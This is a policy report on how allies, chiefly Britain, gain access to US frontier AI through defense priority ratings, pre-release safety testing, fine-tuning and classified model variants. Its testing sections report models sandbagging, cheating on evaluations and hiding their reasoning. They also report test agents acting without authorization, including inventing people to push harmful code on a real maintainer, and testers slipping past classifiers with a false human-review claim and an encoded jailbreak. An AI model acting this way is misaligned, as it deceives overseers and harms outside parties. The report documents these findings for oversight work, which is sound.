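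Britain is reportedly lobbying for a list of approved countries. The United States Studies Centre also wants priority for trusted allies, and suggests that developers could instead open the strongest models to national security agencies and vetted defenders. A country list would save time if it let a British hospital skip a separate review in Washington. The developer would still have to check the hospital's security, because a stolen account is just as dangerous in a friendly country.

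In December 2025, Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government*, promised British scientists priority access to four Google DeepMind systems. These are AlphaEvolve (which designs algorithms), AlphaGenome (which helps interpret DNA), AI co-scientist (a virtual research collaborator) and the WeatherNext forecasting models. They could be very useful to a laboratory, but the announcement doesn't specify how much access scientists will get, when they will get each new version, whom they will come ahead of, or what remedy they will have if the promise is broken. Google DeepMind could therefore keep its promise with either a generous program or a short waiting list.

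### Priority ratings for defense orders

In the United States, the Defense Production Act already lets the government require companies to fill certain orders first, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) sets out much of the procedure. A company must fill an order with a priority rating before any unrated order if it could not otherwise deliver the rated order on time. There are two ratings, DO and DX, and DX orders take priority over DO orders. The Department of Defense gives the vast majority of its contracts a DO rating, and only the secretary can approve a DX rating. A company with a rated order must pass the rating on to its suppliers, so a firm building a navigation system under a DO rating uses that rating to buy the semiconductors. Willfully violating these rules is a crime, but they do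 not require a company to lower its price for rated orders.

Britain can ask to use this system by two routes, though American officials may refuse on either. The first is its security of supply arrangement with the US Department of War (the Defense Department), under which each country may request priority delivery from the other's companies. The British government would sponsor a request for a military order and send it to the Pentagon office that handles the act. The order would have to support a program that the secretary has found, in writing, to promote US national defense, which can include military assistance to a foreign country. If American officials agreed, the rating would legally bind the American company, whereas British companies only join a voluntary code and promise every reasonable effort. The second route covers critical infrastructure abroad. An ally could in principle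 seek a rating for the AI agents that check its railway signals, and the Department of Homeland Security would decide whether the work qualifies.

The rules probably cover inference. They apply to "industrial resources," which include all materials, services and facilities not assigned to another department, and services include any effort needed for national defense programs. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, describes the priority power as letting the government jump to the front of a developer's API queue, and notes that agencies regularly use it for software and IT services. However, under the regulation, a company that needs computers as equipment, rather than as parts of what it is making, must ask for special permission to apply a priority rating to the purchase. A rating would therefore move an ally up the queue for existing chips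 more easily than it would bring in new ones.

A priority rating would help less with a restricted model. Rozenshtein notes that a company may normally reject a rated order for a service it does not provide, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A developer could argue that it does not sell the model to the public, or that vetting is one of its regular terms. The government could fairly dispute this if the developer already served other organizations of the same kind. But a rating would not replace an export license, and the bureau that runs the priority system also runs export controls.

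Ratings could also hurt an ally without one. If the Pentagon placed large rated orders for inference during a crisis, the developer would have to fill them before the ally's unrated reservation, whatever the ally's contract promised. With a DO rating, the ally's order would have the same priority as most Pentagon contracts but would still come after any rated DX. If ratings were not enough, the government could issue allocation orders, which divide up the supply directly. eCFR's *Allocation Actions* limits these orders to shortages that the priority system cannot resolve or would make much worse for the normal economy, and according to Rozenshtein, governments have barely used the power since the Korean War.

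An ally that relied on a rating in a long crisis would also depend on Congress to keep the act in force. After most of the act's powers lapsed at the end of September 2025, agencies could not issue new rated contracts, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Congress extended the powers to September 30, 2026, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill to add five more years. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported that the administration was using the act again in October 2026, for fuel.

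### Compensation and revocability

Guaranteed capacity and admission to restricted models mainly restore an ally's ability to use frontier AI. With enough of both, its ministries could do nearly everything with a model that American agencies do through the same API. Admission can matter more than volume when a few weeks' head start lets defenders fix vulnerabilities. Reserved capacity also gives some assurance against commercial shortages. It does little to expand the ally's freedom to adapt the model or to improve the ally's skills or income, and at $2 billion a year the ally would be paying for a noticeable share of the developer's research.

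British defense guidance counts a supply as secure only if Britain can, where necessary, use it under its own control and free of third-party constraints. API access fails that test, as the June cutoff showed. A developer can also remove an organization from a restricted list, or decline to renew a 30-day reservation without breaking any promise. An ally can reduce these risks with a longer term, a notice period and a contract for reserved capacity at a second developer. The second contract helps only against an order that names particular models, as the June order did.

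An ally whose access is cut off keeps the software repairs already made, but any agents still working stop partway through their tasks. The ally therefore needs saved copies of the agents' progress in a form that another model can continue from.

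## Early access for government evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gets access to models before their release, which no API contract offers, and sometimes to versions that no customer will ever see. Developers have allowed this voluntarily since Britain set up the institute in 2023. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked two of these developers to hold back new models until American evaluators had tested them first.

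### What evaluators receive

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes in unusual detail what the company gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Testers first need a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one point in its training. They only need to be able to send it tasks, so the weights can stay with the developer. A checkpoint gives an early indication of how the finished model will behave, though later training may change that behavior. In November 2025, for example, AISI published tests for unintended behavior on a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5.

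A released model refuses many dangerous requests, which makes it hard to tell how much it could help someone who got past its safeguards. Anthropic therefore gave the testers versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, including "helpful-only" variants, which do not refuse. They could measure the model's full abilities on an unprotected version, develop an attack there, and then refine it against stronger and stronger protection.

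Part of that protection comes from classifiers, separate programs that score text for signs of misuse and block whatever scores too high. A customer usually learns only that a request failed. The government testers saw the scores, so they could tell whether a change of wording brought them closer to getting through. They also had the design of the safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and details of what Anthropic prohibits. They found that falsely stating that a human had reviewed the text could get it past an early classifier, and Anthropic patched the flaw. They also built a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting harmful answers, by encoding the exchange so that the classifiers missed it. Anthropic responded by redesigning the safeguards.

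Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Testers who can read it can learn things that a score doesn't show, such as whether a model failed a test because it lacked the skill or because it deliberately underperformed, and whether it passed by cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. But this written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating reasoning. Astra was also able to underperform without being noticed when OpenAI told it to do so.

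Finally, testers need time for the developer to fix the problems they find, and then to attack the repaired version. Anthropic was in daily contact with both institutes during critical phases. Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that a review after release can still find problems, but not in time to change the safeguards before launch.

Removing safeguards also creates risks that testers must contain. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models with some filters off and with access to the open internet. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents had taken 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of those actions. In the worst case, an agent offered harmful code to a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it.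 The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm outside the test. An ally that wants to test models this way needs to be good at containing them.

### An attack in 32 steps

In April 2026, AISI tested how well Mythos Preview could carry out cyberattacks, while British banks were still waiting to use the model for defense. Part of the evaluation used capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025.

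Each puzzle tests one skill, whereas a real attack can involve dozens of steps across many machines. To test whether models can carry out such an attack, AISI had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours. The testers gave Mythos Preview access to the network, told it to attack, and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

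Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The network was also an easy target, with no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network, and said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. The token limit may have made the model look weaker than it was, since it was still improving when it reached the limit. AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it, but got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is only weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

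These findings were soon out of date. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that about a month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of the same model, which took over the company network in six of ten attempts. The rise from three to six could be luck. But the newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and AISI was already building harder tests with active defenses, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. If Britain had lost access after the first test, its defenders would have underestimated the model within weeks.

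### The order of June 2

The British and American institutes used to test models together. They agreed in April 2024 to share access, and by December they had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In May 2026 the US government expanded its own testing through agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

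On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom they may choose together with the government. The order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

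BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The order does not mention allied evaluators. AISI would presumably be one of the other trusted partners, so it would get access after the American review, and nothing in the order entitles it to access before the public release.

The US government had finished a voluntary testing framework by August 4, when it met AI companies to discuss it (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). There was no plan to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). An ally therefore cannot read the rules that may decide when its testers get access to a model.

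It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes it as voluntary in form. But *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that a company the Pentagon has just blacklisted can hardly refuse, and that early-access status may help other companies win contracts. Ten days after the order, the June export directive showed developers what the government could do to them if they disagreed. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration was dictating who could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

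### Mythos 5.1 and the request to wait

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving it to AISI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the *Financial Times* reported that this had never happened with a major model and that comparable American organizations did get access. British officials feared that American AI companies were turning protectionist.

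Anthropic explains that Mythos 5.1 is a less restricted version of its public model, Fable 5.1. AISI could therefore have tried Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but it had no access in the weeks before release. It also had no access to Mythos 5.1, which would carry out requests that Fable 5.1 blocks. That access matters most for measuring what an attacker could achieve.

Anthropic gave no public reason. It said that only US organizations could use the model for now and that it was working with the US government to add international partners. But Mythos 5 had also been limited to US organizations, and AISI had still tested it. The reason may be AISI's accident with Mythos 5, after which Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations. But the accident would not explain why comparable American bodies got the new model, unless Anthropic trusted their containment more.

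AISI did get to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in the same period, the Cabinet Office told IT Pro (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. AISI's access to such a model suggests that the US government was not simply trying to keep dangerous models away from foreign testers.

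On September 24 *Politico* reported a likelier explanation, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official called this the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". AISI's work on Astra is consistent with such a policy if American testers had already finished testing that model. Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models on September 22 (Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, takes these to be the ones they held back from AISI, though others' accounts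 of the *Politico* report do not name the models.

The White House wanted to make US systems secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This is a good argument for delaying a wide release, because some of the new users may be attackers. It is a weaker argument for withholding the models from a few government testers, who could help find the flaws that need fixing. But every extra place where a model runs with its safeguards off adds some risk of theft or escape, and AISI had just had an incident resembling an escape.

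On October 11 the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed the request. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the *Telegraph*'s account that the change also covered Google DeepMind and followed private lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Butcher writes that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing models, but the other reports describe a request.

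Neither the White House nor the companies had confirmed the reversal when the story came out. In late November, AISI's public list of its work still had no evaluation of Mythos 5.1 or 5.2. AISI may have tested them without publishing the results. Press reports are the only evidence outsiders have that access is back, until AISI or a developer reports a result on a model from after October.

### What early access is worth

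Early access gives an ally's defenders some warning. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. When AISI tests a new closed model, it can therefore tell British defenders roughly how good at hacking the models anyone can download may be a few months later. If an American review delayed AISI's test from a month before release to release day, defenders would lose little of that warning time. If AISI never gets the unrestricted version, defenders may not learn what the model can do until someone else tests it or an attacker uses a similar one.

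Early warning helps only if defenders act on it. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI advised organizations to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs. Organizations should already have been doing this, but the test made it more urgent and gave the government a reason to require it. RUSI also cautions against treating early access as valuable in itself, because success on a benchmark is a poor guide to what a model will add to a real operation.

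The expertise the ally gains will probably last longer. AISI has built its own simulated networks and testing software, and in February 2026 it published an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If developers stopped cooperating, it could still use these on any model it can buy or download. But this expertise is in testing models, and it would only partly help Britain train one.

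AISI's independence also helps the government judge what developers say about their own products. OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than its predecessor and less likely overall to break security restrictions. On September 28, AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (which plant malicious code in software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both statements can be true because the tests differ, but a government that had read only OpenAI's summary would have had a more favorable view of Astra's safety.

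An ally also gets some influence over safeguards, as Anthropic's redesign shows, but only as an adviser, because the developer decides what to fix and when to release. AISI has found some way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

None of this lets the rest of the government use the model. Narayan planned in October to deploy frontier AI to protect Whitehall departments from cyberattacks. The departments will need a contract with a developer for that, and AISI's good relations with Anthropic do not give them any reserved capacity.

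### Whether Britain can rely on it

After the Mythos 5.1 report, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious". McBride argues that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. A British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models could then look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

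Others think AISI is too useful to shut out. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, says AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI and calls the Mythos 5.1 decision a worrying precedent. Olson (2026) argues in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* that Britain is better placed than the United States to oversee AI. AISI has also helped developers by finding holes in Anthropic's classifiers before criminals could.

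That usefulness gives developers a reason to keep sending models. It does much less to protect AISI when the White House asks them to stop, because a developer would risk far more by refusing than by losing some good testing. AISI was as skilled in September as in April, but it still lost access. The reported reversal suggests that Washington also sees some value in British testing, or at least in British goodwill, and the two institutes had worked together in July on the Chinese model Kimi K3. But if Narayan's lobbying restored access, that access depends on relations between the two governments, which can change in a week. McBride's estimate of two years is a guess, but Britain would be wise to plan as if it were right.

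Losing this kind of access is also easy to overlook, because a developer can end it by not sharing its next model, without revoking any existing access. The developer owes no notice or explanation for withholding a model it never promised.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concludes that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The EU has moved partway towards this with Articles 91 and 92 of its AI Act, which let its AI Office demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. RUSI prefers these published powers to the secret American threshold, but notes that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and did not get Mythos 5.1. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, so its experience is weak evidence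 about the law.

A British law could require developers to let AISI test a model before they sell it in Britain. It would be most useful against an informal request like the one in September, because a developer could tell the White House that British law left it no choice. It could backfire against a binding American order, because a developer that could not obey both governments would probably obey its own and keep the model out of Britain, leaving both AISI and British users without it. The law would also have to specify which versions AISI gets and how early, since a developer could otherwise comply by handing over the fully protected model the day before launch. Even then, it could hardly compel the daily conversations that made the earlier testing productive.

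The amendments that Narayan was reportedly planning in October would instead tighten the rules on how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches. A testing law would cover a case like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not offer to anyone in Britain, only if it applied to Fable 5.1 and entitled AISI to test that model with its safeguards off.

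## Fine-tuning rights

Fine-tuning rights let an ally change a model, whereas AISI's testers can only study one before its release. Fine-tuning helps most with tasks that a model does badly from ordinary instructions, such as following a ministry's unusual procedures. In late 2026, however, developers mostly offer it on older or smaller models, and OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service.

### What goes in and what comes out

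Suppose the transport ministry wants a model to report flaws in signalling software the way the ministry's engineers would. The cheapest method is to write better instructions and include a few sample reports with each request. Google Cloud advises customers to start there and to fine-tune only if they need better results or the model keeps making the same mistakes.

For supervised fine-tuning, the ministry supplies pieces of code, each paired with the report an engineer wrote about it. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 of these pairs. The training program measures how likely the model was to write the engineer's report, then slightly adjusts some numbers to make that report more likely. It usually goes through the whole set several times. The tuned model then imitates the engineers on code it has not seen. Preference tuning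 is similar but uses pairs of answers with the better one marked. It suits qualities, such as tone, that people recognize more easily than they define.

Reinforcement fine-tuning suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than writing one. The ministry supplies problems and a program that scores answers. As Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* explains, the model tries many answers, receives a score for each, and gradually shifts towards the kind that score well. The ministry could plant known flaws in old code and give the model 1 point for finding one and -1 for missing it. A few dozen problems may be enough. But a careless scoring rule that rewarded the model for the number of flaws it reported would teach it to report flaws that do not exist.

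### The arithmetic of adapters

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. It needs a lot of computing power, and the operator must store and run a separate copy of the whole model for each customer. Developers usually leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on called an adapter. The most common kind is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA.

Most of a model's weights are in matrices, which are large grids of numbers. A matrix W with d rows and k columns holds dk numbers. LoRA trains two much smaller matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where r is a small number called the rank. During inference the model uses W + BA instead of W. The adapter consists of B and A, so it has r(d + k) numbers.

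If d and k are both 16,384 and r is 16, the original matrix has 268,435,456 numbers and the adapter has 524,288, or about 0.2% as many. At two bytes per number, the adapter takes up about one megabyte and the original matrix about 537. Raising the rank to 64 makes the adapter four times as large, which is still under 1% of the original.

The correction BA reduces its input to only 16 numbers, which limits how much it can change the model. That is often enough to teach a report format or a narrow skill, but it may not be enough to teach a language the model barely knows. Raising the rank loosens this limit but requires more data and longer training.

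An adapter is also a set of corrections to one particular set of weights. Its matrices may not fit another model, and even if they do, the corrections will be wrong for that model's weights. An ally could own its adapter and store it at home, yet be unable to use it if the holder of the base model refused to serve it. For the same reason, a developer can hand over an adapter without giving away its model. An ally should ask for a copy, if only because an adapter trained on secret documents may contain traces of them.

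### Whose machines hold the data and the result

To use Google's service, the ministry uploads its examples to Google's storage. A user in the forum thread *Privacy on Gemini Finetuning* quotes Google's terms, which bar the company from training its models on customer data without permission. But the data still sits on machines that an American company runs. The ministry can encrypt the tuned model with a key it manages. It could withdraw the key to stop others from using the model, but the key would not let it run the model anywhere else.

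Location can also limit fine-tuning. In November 2026 Google began offering Gemini 3.8 Flash in Canada and Japan, with processing inside each country for customers whose data must stay there. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), customers can fine-tune the model only through its American and EU endpoints. A Japanese ministry could therefore use the standard model without sending data abroad, but would have to send its training data abroad to fine-tune it.

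An ally that tunes an open-weight model on its own hardware avoids both problems. The training examples stay on its premises, and it stores both the adapter and the base model. It can also choose full fine-tuning, which Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes as costlier but potentially better. But the ally starts with a weaker model than the best closed ones. A locked machine at the ally's site could let it tune a closed model on local data. NVIDIA says its chips can protect fine-tuning data when a customer runs Gemini in its own data center.

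Cloud companies sometimes describe a tuned model as the customer's property. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* says the knowledge customers put into a tuned model "stays yours". An ally should find out whether this includes the right to move the whole model elsewhere. Microsoft lets customers copy tuned OpenAI models between regions and subscriptions, but only within one organization's Microsoft account. Such a copy would help if a data center were lost, but it wouldn't protect the ally if Microsoft cut off access.

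### When the base model retires

An ally can lose a model it has tuned on a developer's service even if no one decides to cut off the ally's access. Developers retire old models to free up chips and avoid maintaining many versions, and they usually retire the models tuned from them too.

OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, along with every version customers have fine-tuned from them. It announced this on October 14, giving three months' notice, although it promises in its policy at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. An ally should therefore get its notice period into a contract. OpenAI also says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown, and a government would want to negotiate for this.

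The same tuned model can run longer on Microsoft's cloud than at OpenAI. Under the schedule Microsoft published in June 2026, the standard GPT-4.1 retires there in October 2026, but customers' tuned versions can run until October 2027, nine months after they stop at OpenAI. Retirement dates can also change; in February, Microsoft planned to switch off tuned GPT-4o models at the end of March 2027, but by June it had postponed this by six months.

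Google Cloud blocks new tuning of a model one month before its retirement date, and all use of the model after that date. Customers can therefore lose a tuned model before they can tune a replacement. A customer whose production service ran on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for help in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*. The model was due to shut down on June 17, 2026, and Google did not yet let customers tune any of its successors. Google later postponed the shutdown until at least October 16, but a ministry in that position would have had to plan for the earlier date.

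If the ally has tuned an open-weight model on its own machines, retirement ends only the original developer's support. The model keeps working, and the ally can decide when a newer one is worth tuning.

### What developers offer at the end of 2026

OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on May 7, 2026. On July 2 it also shut out organizations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. An ally that has never fine-tuned an OpenAI model can therefore no longer start using the standard service. OpenAI calls this service "self-serve", so a private arrangement may still be possible.

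Microsoft offers reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 only to invited customers. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and OpenAI now recommends GPT-6.1 Sol in its place. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) introduced a service for reinforcement training within a customer's "compliance boundary", using the customer's data and procedures. In June the service was in private preview, and customers could access it only through Microsoft's engineers.

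Google offers the most open fine-tuning of a recent model. On November 20 it made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available. Its reinforcement fine-tuning service covers two older small models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Running a tuned model from the Gemini 3 generation onwards costs 1.5 times the standard price. Google also released three Gemini 4 models in November, and its announcements list many features but not tuning.

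Customers can fine-tune Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock* described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for tuning Claude models. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Claude 3 Haiku in June 2026, alongside several of Amazon's Nova models.

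So an ally that buys tuning on standard terms usually has to choose between a tuned model that is behind the frontier and a frontier model it cannot tune. A privileged arrangement would be worth having if it removed that choice. To do that, it would have to apply the terms that a capacity guarantee sets for new models to tuning as well, and keep the old tuned version running until the ally had tested the new one.

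### How much tuning helps

Vendors' published gains come mostly from business customers. In Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, the South Korean company SK Telecom reported 73% more positive feedback on its agents' responses and a 37% improvement in its performance measures for telecoms tasks. A 73% increase could mean a rise from 10% to about 17% or from 50% to nearly 87%. The results also date from 2024 and concern a small model, which had more room to improve than a current one.

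In a more useful comparison, Microsoft says that a version of one of its own models tuned for Excel matches GPT-5.4 at spreadsheet work and runs more efficiently. If that holds for government work, a ministry with one narrow task it repeats millions of times could save a lot of money and depend less on frontier models. The comparison is weaker evidence about a general assistant in Icelandic or Welsh, which has to handle any subject a citizen raises.

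A government considering a national-language model should run its own trial, with several hundred questions that it keeps out of the training data. Native speakers should grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The trial should compare the tuned model with an untuned version of the same model given careful instructions, and with the newest untuned model. The last comparison matters most, because switching to a newer general model may improve performance in that language more than tuning does.

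### Why developers restrict it

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards because it changes the same weights that developers adjusted when they trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A customer can do this deliberately by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it complies with harmful requests. It can also happen by accident, because hundreds of harmless examples that always end in a helpful answer may teach the model to refuse less often.

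A developer can screen the training data, test the tuned model before switching it on, and keep separate filters around it. These steps take staff time for each customer, and screening is harder when the customer's data is secret. Offering tuning only on models that could do little harm even without safeguards is safer, but it excludes the models that allies most want. A cyber defense agency has a legitimate need for a model that refuses less, but the developer may prefer to make that model itself.

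OpenAI may be closing its fine-tuning service mainly for reasons other than safety. One user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* (2026) guessed that the company was short of chips. Newer models also follow instructions better, so fewer customers may need tuning. Both explanations should worry an ally that relies on tuning. Good relations with Washington would not stop a developer from dropping a product with too few buyers.

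### What the ally learns and what it can take elsewhere

Fine-tuning restores part of an ally's freedom to adapt a model and a small part of the ally's skills. The ally's staff learn to collect and clean data, design scoring rules, notice when a model is exploiting those rules, and measure whether a new version is really better. Frontier developers need people with all of these skills.

Staff who use a managed service learn much less about training itself. sechub.in's *Mastering Model Adaptation*, a repost of a Google Cloud article, advertises that customers need not set up chips, manage saved versions or write training loops. Staff also do not learn how to assemble trillions of words of training data, choose a model's design, or keep tens of thousands of chips working together for months. They learn more of this by tuning an open-weight model on the ally's own hardware, but on a far smaller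 scale. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly count control over data and inference as within reach for most states, but frontier training as out of reach.

A cutoff takes away both the original model and any version tuned on the developer's service. If the ally kept copies of its training examples, scoring programs and tests, it can still use them with another model. Microsoft was counting on this in February when it invited OpenAI's customers to bring their data and existing code to its own service. Examples that the ally's staff wrote are the safest to reuse, because a contract may forbid training another model on answers from the developer's model.

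Trained staff are the hardest part to replace, and they can leave. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. This should make it somewhat easier for allies to keep their staff.

The training run may be cheap. Microsoft automatically pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job when it reaches $5,000, which suggests that many jobs cost less. Most of the delay after a cutoff would come from finding a new base model, adjusting the data to suit it, and testing the result until the ministry trusted it with railway signals. The ally can do most of that work in advance by tuning an open-weight model on the same examples each time it updates its main model.

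## Classified and defense-tuned model variants

A developer that won't let customers retrain its best model may still retrain it for a government. Anthropic did this for American national security agencies with Claude Gov, a family of models it announced in 2025. A similar variant could let an ally use frontier AI on its own classified information, which it cannot send to an ordinary API. There is no public evidence that any ally has one.

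### From a commercial model to a classified one

Commercial models refuse some work that is routine for soldiers and intelligence analysts. A cautious model may decline to summarize a report because it is marked secret, or to estimate what a missile would do to a bridge. The developer can reduce these refusals by training the model further on examples of lawful military work. Anthropic says Claude Gov refuses less when handling classified material and is better at understanding intelligence documents, cybersecurity data, and the languages and dialects that matter to its customers. Anthropic's announcement contains no measurements, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gains are.

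Users and developers may disagree about how far to reduce refusals. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the Pentagon sought a contract clause calling for a version with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected the clause and that the signed contract omits it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document containing the clause was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. A very low refusal rate is also a security risk, because the model will help a spy who has gained access to the network.

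The developer also changes the terms of use. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes an early compromise that loosened the company's general policy for government users but kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons design, censorship and malicious cyber operations. Changing the terms does not retrain the model, so it may still refuse work that the contract allows or do work that the contract forbids.

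Finally, the model has to run on a network that officials have approved for classified information. The US military grades its cloud systems by Impact Level. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), Level 5 is the highest for unclassified information, Level 6 is for classified data, and Level 7 goes up to top secret. Classified networks are separate from the internet, so the model needs chips inside them. Anthropic's *Responsible AI that meets government needs* says that Claude Gov runs in classified environments on Amazon's cloud. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* cites a person familiar with Claude Gov who said it can work at the top secret level.

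### The Pentagon's agreements

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting" (CDAO, 2025). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes these prototypes as the basis for the tools now on classified networks. But the Pentagon had committed only $2 million under OpenAI's contract, according to Poulson in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*.

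Anthropic was the first of the four to supply models for classified work, through a partnership with the data analytics company Palantir. OpenAI agreed to a classified deployment on February 27, 2026. On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight already had permission to operate on classified networks. In July, a letter from Senator Warren's office, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), complained that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the contracts' safeguards.

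OpenAI has published more of its terms than the others. According to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon may use its models for "all lawful purposes". The models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. OpenAI controls the safety software around them, updates the classifiers, and has engineers with security clearances work alongside the users. It can end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

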